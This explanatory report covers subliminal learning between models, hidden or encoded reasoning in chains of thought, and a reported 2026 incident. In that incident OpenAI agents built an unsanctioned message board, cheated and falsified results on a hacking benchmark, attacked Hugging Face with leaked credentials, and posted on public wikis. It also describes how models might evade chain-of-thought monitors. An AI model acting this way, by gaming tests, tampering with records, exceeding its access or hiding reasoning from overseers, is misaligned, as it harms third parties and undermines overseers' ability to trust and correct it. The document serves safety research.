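But Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, for add-ons of every size. Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each size and found that the smallest add-ons transferred the most. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 examples, training all the weights also produced strong transfer,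 so the effect is not just an artefact of LoRA.

Feng and colleagues suggest that both small add-ons and large datasets favour simple solutions. A student with plenty of capacity and few examples can memorise each list of numbers. With less capacity or far more lists, it does better by learning the general tendency behind them, which here comes from loving cats.

Another finding by Nief and colleagues has held up better. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with an opening instruction identifying it as ChatGPT. The trained model mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with the same instruction, but in only 13% without it, not much above the original model's 9%. A developer could easily miss a trait like this by testing the model under slightly different conditions. Asking about the trait directly can also fail to reveal it. Many of Feng and colleagues'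 student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's favourite in answers to everyday questions.

### When the models differ

Tang and colleagues tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions with different starting weights or training text. They counted how many students gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured the typical gain among those students.

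| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger and more reliable. A few runs gained well above the typical amount, including 61 points for one pair of Pythia models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues caution that their strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at ordinary language. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

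How often each number appears may explain part of the exception. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones in which each number appeared as often as it had in the originals. These random sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer within the same model in the Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. This contrasts with the shuffling test on GPT-4.1 nano, so different models may carry the trait in different ways.

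*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and argues that the teacher and student must start from the same model, because otherwise the student's weights would not link the odd patterns in the numbers to the trait that caused them. Tang and colleagues' results contradict the strict version of this claim, but the argument may still explain why transfer is so much stronger between copies of one model.

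Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary text. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on "phantom transfer", a teacher model with a fondness for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday questions. A filter then removes any answer that refers to the country, with help from a language model told what to look for. Students from other model families can still acquire the preference. Later investigations found that the remaining answers contained subtle traces of it, which people and language models could often identify. A student could learn the preference from those traces through ordinary training, even if it shared no weights with the teacher.

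Shah, Chooi and colleagues (2026) use a broader term, covert influence, in *Covert influence between language models*. Feng and colleagues describe it as a student acquiring a teacher's bias from training data in which a human reader or a language model judge finds little or no trace of that bias. The term covers both the owl experiment and phantom transfer, though their causes may differ. Shah and colleagues treat covert influence as an unexpected form of generalisation, in which training on one kind of task changes behaviour on another. They also found that the effect is stronger when the teacher's bias makes the training examples especially likely.

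### Is this signalling?

The owl experiment has most of the elements of covert signalling. The teacher's preference is the information, the freedom to choose numbers provides the cover, and the shared weights act as a convention. The student changes its behaviour, and a developer who reads the data notices nothing. Subliminal learning therefore counts as covert signalling in the broad sense defined earlier, which doesn't require intent.

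But the teacher doesn't choose its message. One of Simmons's prisoners could write "tonight" or "tomorrow", whereas a teacher that loves owls passes on that love. Sztyber-Betley compares the student to someone who picks up a teacher's accent while learning mathematics. An accent reveals where a person comes from, though most people don't intend it to.

Training adjusts the student's weights to predict the numbers better, and its preference for owls changes as a side effect, so the student doesn't have to find a message about owls in the numbers. In one kind of covert influence that Feng and colleagues studied, an owl-loving teacher only selected examples from an existing collection of answers, and students trained on that selection came to favour owls. These results are therefore weak evidence that a model could send a secret of its choice to another model, or that it would try to.

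The pattern is also not perfectly hidden in Cachin's sense. If an owl-loving teacher wrote every list with exactly the same probability as a neutral teacher, students could not learn the preference from the lists. An observer with a neutral copy of the teacher and enough samples could in principle tell that the two teachers' numbers differ, but this would not reveal what the difference means or how it would affect a student.

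Sztyber-Betley calls subliminal learning "a weak effect" and says that not every paragraph of AI-written text carries a hidden message. The experiments also make transfer easier, because every example in a dataset comes from one teacher with one strong trait. Developers who train new versions of a model on an older version's output come closest to these conditions. Oskar Hollinsworth, a research engineer who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that he thinks accidents are more likely than misuse at the largest AI companies. A misaligned model could pass on its faults by writing training data, without planning to, so finding no plan in its reasoning would not show that the data was safe.

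## Can a model's written reasoning carry meaning that its readers miss?

Searching a model's reasoning for a plan works only if the model writes the plan in a form people can read. A language model does a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so it has to solve a long problem in steps, writing down intermediate results and reading them back as it continues. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes this chain of thought as the model's notes to itself.

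A chain of thought is a message from the model to its own later steps. The weights are the same at every step, so the model could use a convention that no outside reader knows. Hashim reports that OpenAI caught misbehaviour during training by monitoring chains of thought, and that many people think better monitoring would have let the company stop a later hacking incident sooner.

### Four ways a reader can miss the reasoning

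A model may do part of its reasoning without writing it down. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how much by testing 14 models on questions they must answer without writing any reasoning first. GPT-5.5 got half of the questions right when they were ones that take people about three minutes, and this time horizon has doubled roughly every year for frontier models since 2019. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, may be well ahead of that trend. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated its time horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That is more than three doublings, although the institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

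The written reasoning can also give a false account of why a model answered as it did. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, a deliberate change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change. This misleads the reader, but it doesn't pass hidden information to the model's later steps.

Sometimes a model writes out its real reasoning, but the writing has become shorthand. The institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than earlier models. People can generally follow it, but it contains more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense with more context. The institute looked at single replies, and has early evidence that the text may become harder to read later in a long task.

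Only encoded reasoning, in which ordinary-looking text has a second meaning that the model's later steps use, is covert signalling in the strict sense.

These cases can look alike on the page, but they should respond differently if someone rewords the text before the model continues.

| Kind | What the text contains | Likely effect of rewording it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten reasoning | Nothing about the missing step | Little change in accuracy |
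| False account | Reasons that did not produce the answer | Little change in accuracy |
| Shorthand | The real reasoning, in unfamiliar terms | Accuracy falls if the rewording garbles the terms |
| Encoded reasoning | Ordinary text with a second meaning | Accuracy falls because the second meaning is lost |

Written reasoning that seems unrelated to a model's answer doesn't necessarily contain a hidden message. OpenAI's testers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else in its chain of thought. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. The question mainly tests memory, so Astra probably didn't need the written reasoning to answer it.

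### Reasoning without words

A model's words can carry much less information than its internal state can hold. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits. The model chooses that token using an internal state that is a vector, or list of numbers. A vector of 4,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 64,000 bits, though a model would use only part of that capacity. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes models that, for part of their reasoning, don't turn the vector into words but feed it directly into the next step. People often call reasoning in this form neuralese.

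An early example is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues released in December 2024. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that the researchers compared it with a version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning. On one logic test, both were 98.8% accurate, but Coconut used about a tenth as many tokens. On another, Coconut scored 97% to the other model's 77.5% and used about a third as many tokens.

Developers can't read neuralese, because its vectors have no built-in translation into text, but they know the model is reasoning there, so the reasoning isn't disguised. It may still be possible to monitor. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), Ramjee deliberately gave a Coconut-style model a hidden fault and detected its misaligned reasoning from the vectors, even when its output looked fine.

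In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do more computation before it has to write anything. Hashim quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, might be the worst development for AI safety to date. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but did not deny that the company used recurrence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that another OpenAI researcher, Tomek Korbak, attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence, not to changes in architecture.

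Both explanations could be partly right. Depth limits how many dependent steps a model can take without writing anything down, but a better-trained model may get more done within the same limit. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate that limit, as part of a broader call for AI companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning their designs allow.

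Recurrent depth is a smaller step than replacing the whole chain of thought with vectors. *What is neuralese?* reports that no publicly available model is known to make the full replacement, and that the benefits are largely undemonstrated. The point about benefits is fair for large models, since Coconut's gains were on GPT-2. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists reasons companies might not build such models. Training them is less efficient because less of the work can run in parallel, and readable reasoning has commercial value.

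### Early demonstrations

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) tested whether hidden notes could help a model tell users what they wanted to hear. GPT-3.5-Turbo was given political questions and a short biography with the user's year of birth and whether the user had liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To infer the user's politics, the model had to work out the election year, then the president, then what the user's opinion of that president implied.

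The researchers trained versions of the model on 2,000 examples each. The version that answered directly couldn't reliably work out the user's politics, but one that wrote out its reasoning could. A third learned to record the election year in harmless-looking wording before answering. On average, it matched users' views significantly more often than the version that answered directly, even though two of its six training runs failed. A control version that used the same wording at random did no better than answering directly, so the improvement came from the information in the wording rather than the extra text.

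The hidden note carried only a little reasoning, just over 4 bits, because there were 18 possible elections. The researchers had also designed the code themselves. They couldn't study naturally occurring cases because there was little sign of any. Lanham and colleagues had earlier found that the exact phrasing of a model's reasoning made little difference to its accuracy on maths and logic problems. Like the table above, this suggests the models weren't relying on a second meaning.

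Paraphrasing is also a possible defence. Roger and Greenblatt found that, under the right conditions, having a model paraphrase the text limited even their best hiding schemes to an average of 3 bits per kilobyte. At that rate, hiding the election year alone would take about 1.4 kilobytes of text, or more than 200 words.

McCarthy, Skaf and colleagues (2025), whose paper describes a model passing information to its "future self", then tested whether training could produce a code that nobody had designed. They penalised models for using particular words in reasoning that the models needed to solve a task. The models used other words instead but still solved the task in the same way. When the penalised words all belonged to one class, a model also learned to replace words from that class that it had not seen in training.

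The result shows that a narrow penalty can remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. It is weaker evidence of disguise, because the monitor was a simple program that searched for listed words. The models only had to avoid those words, not make the text look innocent, and Schulz and colleagues point out that the reasoning stayed legible.

In a harder version, the model had to follow a series of instructions to flip a coin or leave it alone, then give the coin's final position, while keeping its running notes in a form that the monitor wouldn't recognise. *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?* reports that a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, could learn to do this, but that the result was hard to get. Attempts generally stalled because the model either never came across a useful code or found a loophole in the monitor.

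### Why reasoning is harder to hide than a message

Suppose a ball starts under one of five cups and someone rearranges the cups ten times. A model hiding a message about the ball receives a list of the ten positions and works them into an answer to an unrelated question. If it has to hide its reasoning instead, it receives only the starting position and the moves. After each move, it must recover the last position from its own disguised text, work out the new one, and disguise that too, while still writing a sensible answer to the unrelated question.

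Mistakes also do more damage in a hidden calculation than in a hidden message, because a single early error usually spoils every step after it. If a model gets each symbol of a message right 95% of the time, about 95% of the message arrives correctly. At the same accuracy per step, it gets all ten steps of a calculation right only about 60% of the time, and all 24 steps of a longer one about 29% of the time.

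Schulz and colleagues used this cup game and simpler running totals to compare three skills: hiding a message, reasoning in openly illegible text, and reasoning in disguise. They switched off the models' ordinary chain of thought and had them do the hidden work in their answers, so poor control over the chain of thought couldn't explain a failure.

Schulz and colleagues first gave eight frontier models instructions and examples. The models could hide a message well, but when they had to reason in disguise, they got the first few steps right and then did no better than chance. The researchers think the models worked out those first steps without writing and then recorded them. On the cup game, no model was more accurate with disguised reasoning than with no reasoning at all. The researchers also repeated an experiment in which Zolkowski and colleagues had found a small benefit from disguised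 reasoning, and concluded that the benefit probably had another cause.

Next, they trained models directly on correct examples. The table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy at encoding the values.

| Model | Running total, message | Running total, disguised reasoning | Cup game, message | Cup game, disguised reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not within 1,400 |
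| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not within 21,000 | 1,900 | Not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not within 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

In all of these tests, models learned openly illegible reasoning within 200 steps. Models can therefore learn to hide information and to reason in an unfamiliar format, but they struggle to do both at once. Schulz and colleagues suggest that a model has too much to do in the computation for a single token: read the old value, update it, encode the new one and continue the cover text. They did not test this explanation directly.

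The task was much easier with one type of cover, in which the models had to fill a bag with items of different weights by trying several combinations and keeping the best. It hardly matters which combinations a model tries, so it can use those choices to store hidden notes without making its answer worse. GPT-5.5 kept perfect hidden notes with this cover through 24 steps. It answered the hidden problem correctly 92% of the time, compared with 46% without notes and 50% expected from guessing. The other eight models failed.

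Perfect notes don't prove that a model is using them, since it may have worked out the values some other way. To test this, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in the notes of models that had learned the skill through training. Beyond the first three or four steps, none got back to the correct sequence. Some carried the error forward, as a person would if someone altered their working, while others lost track altogether. The researchers call this good but not conclusive evidence that the models relied on their notes.

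### Would training produce encoded reasoning?

Roger and Greenblatt argued that ordinary training could reward encoded reasoning, which carries meaning that readers miss. Developers reward correct answers, but they may also penalise some of the reasoning that leads to them, because it is too long or people dislike its content. A model that could keep using that reasoning without showing it would earn the reward and avoid the penalty. People rarely encode reasoning in their writing, but a model that learns from its own output can develop habits that people don't have. Roger and Greenblatt compared this to AlphaGo, which learned to play Go better than the people whose games it had studied.

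The bag-filling task somewhat supports this argument. Schulz and colleagues gave two models a code and rewarded them only for the final answer to the hidden problem. The smaller Qwen model stayed at chance, but by training step 30, one about eleven times as large was always right and had started using the code for its notes. Scale may therefore matter, although the larger model didn't have to invent the code.

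Models are also gaining control over what their reasoning looks like. OpenAI gave models instructions about the style or content of their chain of thought, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. Following a style rule is much easier than hiding a calculation, but a model that can't follow a style rule is unlikely to be able to hide a calculation.

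The main argument against models learning hidden codes is that a model has to stumble on a working code before training can reward it. Plain language already works, and half-learned codes usually make answers worse. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* similarly suggests that natural language may be a "strong local optimum", meaning that small changes make things worse even if a better option exists further away. When Schulz and colleagues used rewards to train a model to hide a five-step calculation in answers to maths questions, its encoding accuracy was only 69% after 760 steps, although it had learned to hide a message in about 100 steps.

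Leaving the reasoning out may also be easier than disguising it. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told Astra to attack a decoy system. When they added that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, Astra wrote much less, although nobody had told it to avoid the monitor. Some successful attacks contained no written reasoning. A model can leave its reasoning out only on tasks it can do without writing it down, but the unwritten-reasoning results suggest that the number of such tasks is growing. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing".

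OpenAI also tested tasks that Astra couldn't do without notes. It asked the model to secretly solve a maths problem while working on software, choosing problems that normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions noticed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost completely failed some problems that it could usually solve openly. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide complex reasoning of this kind. The monitor had an advantage, though, because it had been told to look for irrelevant maths.

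Some training makes reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) studied models that learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. Their chains of thought sometimes became more informative early in training, but this depended heavily on the training data, and better reasoning scores didn't reliably lead to it. The improvement came mainly from less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not from the answers depending more on the written reasoning. It is therefore not a strong reason to expect reasoning to stay plain when training penalises what the model writes.

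The evidence so far suggests that encoded reasoning is most likely when a task is too long to do without notes, training penalises honest notes, and the text that would hide the reasoning involves many choices that don't matter. Coding agents often make such choices, such as when naming variables, and Schulz and colleagues think monitors should pay particular attention to them. However, the strongest training tests have used small and medium-sized models, while researchers have mostly tested frontier models by giving them instructions without training them. Schulz and colleagues could not afford large training runs on frontier models and have invited safety teams at the leading labs to try them.

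## Have AI agents communicated without permission outside planned experiments?

Researchers set up most of the cases described so far to study how AI systems behave. Between May and July 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated without permission while the company was training and testing them for other purposes. In July, about 1,200 of them shared one message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

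OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August 2026, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote the second report with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They worked at OpenAI's offices, where they could read the agents' messages and chains of thought.

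### From one note to a message board

OpenAI runs its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared store of software packages called Artifactory. The store did not isolate its users from one another, so one agent could find what another had left there.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes like this, and over time they added their own. The agents used login details that OpenAI had given them and didn't have to break into anything.

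Some OpenAI staff saw signs of this early. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to a hacking test called ExploitGym, where they worked out that agents were using the store as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the store. By 6 July, OpenAI had replaced it with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents still did not know about the board or see why the communication mattered.

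OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next afternoon agents were writing to each other again, this time in folder names. Late that evening, an agent that had not seen these messages started what became the main message board by using a folder name to ask other agents for help. It had known for seven hours that it could create folders in the store, but it asked for help only after deciding that its task was impossible. One agent that found the board wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." Three hours after the board started, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

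### What the agents wrote

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give enough access. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

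METR sorted the messages from 7 to 13 July into six kinds.

| Kind | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% |

The numbers are approximate because METR sorted most messages by their opening words and left many other entries uncategorised. Most of the uncategorised entries look like pieces of files, which agents had to split up to fit into folder names.

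Much of what the agents shared was about cheating. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts, the records of everything they had done, and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent the next few days trying to fool this check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI never ran it, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flags.

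### How they divided the work

About ten hours after the main board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent became the board's main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work from this coordinator, directly or through other agents.

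The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that could ruin the agents' own tasks. One recruit got approval on the condition that it accept "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead. Another volunteered for a test that might crash its environment, but never reported back. Other agents soon warned everyone not to repeat the test.

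The agents also developed conventions that nobody at OpenAI had given them. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox and announced it, but nobody ever posted there. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long, and other agents then created their own mailboxes too. Agents also used words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid disrupting each other's work. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures and signed 429 messages.

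These conventions didn't always work. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Another acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature. METR found it hard to tell how much the coordination helped, since the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period it studied. But some of the agents' experiments would have been impossible for an agent working alone. For example, an agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't use anything it learns about the scorer after that. On the board, it could arrange for the information to reach agents still working.

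### The attack, and the agents that held back

The attack grew out of the search for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

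About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

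Agents often recognised that the attack went beyond their task, but this rarely stopped them. One concluded that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out of it. A second decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using login details it had no right to. A third wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked for consent on the board. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). A fourth got a reason to take part from the board, as well as tools. It reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

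METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none tried. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised concerns on the message board instead.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July, while investigating a separate security alert, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible.

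### Where did the habit come from?

OpenAI trains its frontier models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. The company believes the models generalised from this training and began looking for other agents even when the tool was switched off. In some training tasks, an agent left notes in a shared system as a memory aid or to test the system. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began exchanging messages there, and training then reinforced this behaviour.

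OpenAI reviewed the chains of thought from one of the training runs behind the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during training, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Such a review can miss communication that agents don't mention in their reasoning.

Generalisation from the collaboration tool may not be the whole explanation. OpenAI trained the internal model while the first message board existed, so the model may also have learned directly that the package store was a good place to find other agents. That would help explain why a board returned a day after testing resumed, since erasing the messages had not changed the model's weights. But the founder of the main board took hours to reach the idea and treated it as a discovery. Training may have made the idea more likely to occur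 to the model without giving it anything like a memory of the first board.

A clearer test would be to train one version of the model without the collaboration tool and another without the shared store, then compare how often each improvises a channel. OpenAI reports no such comparison, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The agents in the test also lacked the instructions OpenAI gives its models in public products. In early experiments with those instructions and the software that normally surrounds the model, models' tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. That figure covers only hacking, so it doesn't show how often the same models would leave each other notes.

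Several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising various kinds of message boards since at least May. METR adds that other companies' agents have reportedly done the same.

### Was it sneaky?

The communication was unsanctioned, and the package store was a covert channel in the broad sense, since nobody had built it to carry messages between agents. One agent called it "a covert mailbox among agents" in its chain of thought. But this was hardly covert signalling, because the agents made little effort to disguise their messages. They began each one with "zz", probably so that other agents would see it first, since their usual tool for reading the store listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. The agents also discussed the board openly in their chains of thought.

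The messages were largely readable, but they were strings of abbreviations, task numbers and agents' names, and METR often needed a lot of context to understand them. Agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The messages resemble the shorthand in Emergence's simulated worlds more than a code meant to hide their meaning from people.

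The files are harder to judge. METR identified 5,855 of them and decoded 4,489, but ran or inspected far fewer. Most were compressed archives, which are an ordinary way to save space. At least 28 used a format for encrypted data, though a reader could still see that agents were exchanging files.

OpenAI's staff had found the board and described it correctly by late June, but the information didn't reach the people who could have acted on it, so the failure wasn't due to the agents hiding the board well. Nobody at OpenAI had the job of checking the package store the way Simmons's warden read every letter. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This monitoring depends on agents continuing to write openly about what they are doing.

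The agents were more deceptive about their own transcripts. METR found that at least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or about 50% under a looser definition. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents made a command appear to produce a result that it had not produced. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, such as replacing one harmless word with another. Agents also tried to remove earlier entries, but METR found no case where they succeeded.

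When agents gave a reason for tampering, they said it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. They showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning.

The two reports seem to conflict on whether the tampering worked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, while METR found false results in the transcripts it read. Both could be right if OpenAI means that the agents never altered the log itself. The log would then have accurately recorded results that were already false.

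Agents sometimes tried to mislead people, mainly at Hugging Face. They gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious files and code changes. One agent considered not posting a method on the message board, in case other agents used it so much that someone fixed the weakness it relied on. Agents also often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, usually because a check was blocking their next step. But neither report gives evidence that agents tried to hide the message board from OpenAI.

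### How much could the investigators see?

METR's researchers took 100 messages at random from the main board and traced 99 to agents whose transcripts they had. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that went through the package store at the time, though agents also exchanged some files through outside services.

But the three researchers had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. An early search for deception missed the falsified results. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one failed to make clear that a dishonest code change was malicious. METR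 noticed no deliberate lying by its AI agents but isn't confident that it would have noticed any.

The researchers searched all the transcripts twelve times for behaviour such as tampering, deceiving people and communicating outside the main board. None of these searches covered steganography, in which an ordinary message carries a second, hidden meaning. The lack of evidence for it is therefore weak evidence that there wasn't any, although the agents had little need for it while nobody was stopping them from writing openly.

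OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first notes in May and the agents' later break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems. METR could not run the internal model because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. The researchers also acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly because they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators.

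### Posts on public websites

On 4 September, nine days after the two reports, outside researchers revealed that agents had also been using a public website. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted 18,000 messages to DSEwiki, a German site, over six weeks. They shared test answers and ways around their restrictions, and discussed how to attack the wiki and impersonate its moderators. The messages carried 3,700 different self-chosen names, but one agent could have used several, so this isn't a count of agents.

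The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is strong. OpenAI has acknowledged the case, and the agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. Their self-identification is weak evidence on its own, since anyone can post to a public wiki under any name and a model can be wrong about who made it. Fortune (2026) compares the wiki to the message board in the Hugging Face incident because agents used both to share ways to cheat on tests.

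The evidence about other websites is weaker. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had his own AI agent search the web for the odd names and repeated phrases in the wiki posts. By 10 September, a volunteer group he belongs to had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds were only a handful of posts, and nobody had independently confirmed many of them. Similar names and phrases can suggest that the same group of agents used two sites, but they don't show which company ran them. Most of the new sites had no confirmed link to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

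A second article in Fortune (2026) describes some of these sites. Between May and July, agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with tasks. On simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task involving Iowa cancer statistics. Agents also requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. Their requests contained queries about FBI crime data and one user's access key, all of which ended up in a public log. Even an agent that can only read web pages may therefore leave information where others can find it, as Lampson's program could through the bill.

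The wiki posts were no better disguised than the messages at OpenAI. They were public but went unnoticed, largely because few people look at an abandoned wiki. The volunteers can read the agents' posts but not their chains of thought, so they have much less evidence than METR had about whether the agents were trying to avoid attention.

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the original report on the wiki, told Axios that OpenAI should have disclosed the case immediately. OpenAI has promised a framework for disclosing similar events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more worried about the communication itself. He expects more capable agents to find more ways to create their own communication systems, which could help them act as a group and develop goals their developers did not intend (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The cases so far provide better evidence of group action than of unintended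 goals. The agents organised themselves, and some gave up their own chances for the group, but most of what they did was still aimed at passing the tests they had been set.

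## What would lead an AI system to signal covertly?

The agents on OpenAI's message board had a reason to communicate but little reason to hide it, because for days nobody stopped them. Covert signalling requires a reason for each, and an AI system could acquire both in three ways. Its reward may depend on sharing something it is required to keep secret. Training may penalise the exchanges that overseers notice, so that the system continues the hidden ones. Or the system may have aims that its operators would oppose, and hide its messages as part of a plan to achieve them.

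The remedy depends on why a system signals covertly. An operator can redesign a reward, and a developer can change what training penalises, but a system with its own aims might respond to either change by looking for another way to signal.

### A reward that conflicts with a rule

In one of the tests by Dineen and colleagues, an agent at a security company knows which of four network connections is malicious. It has instructions to keep this confidential, but its team scores only when a customer's agent blocks the right connection, so it has an incentive to share what it knows.

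Such a conflict can lead to covert signalling only if the secret helps the receiver, the sender shares in the benefit, and the sender gains more than it loses by quietly breaking the rule. If a sender kept signalling after researchers began scoring each agent separately, or after the receiver already had the answer, the shared reward could not be the main cause.

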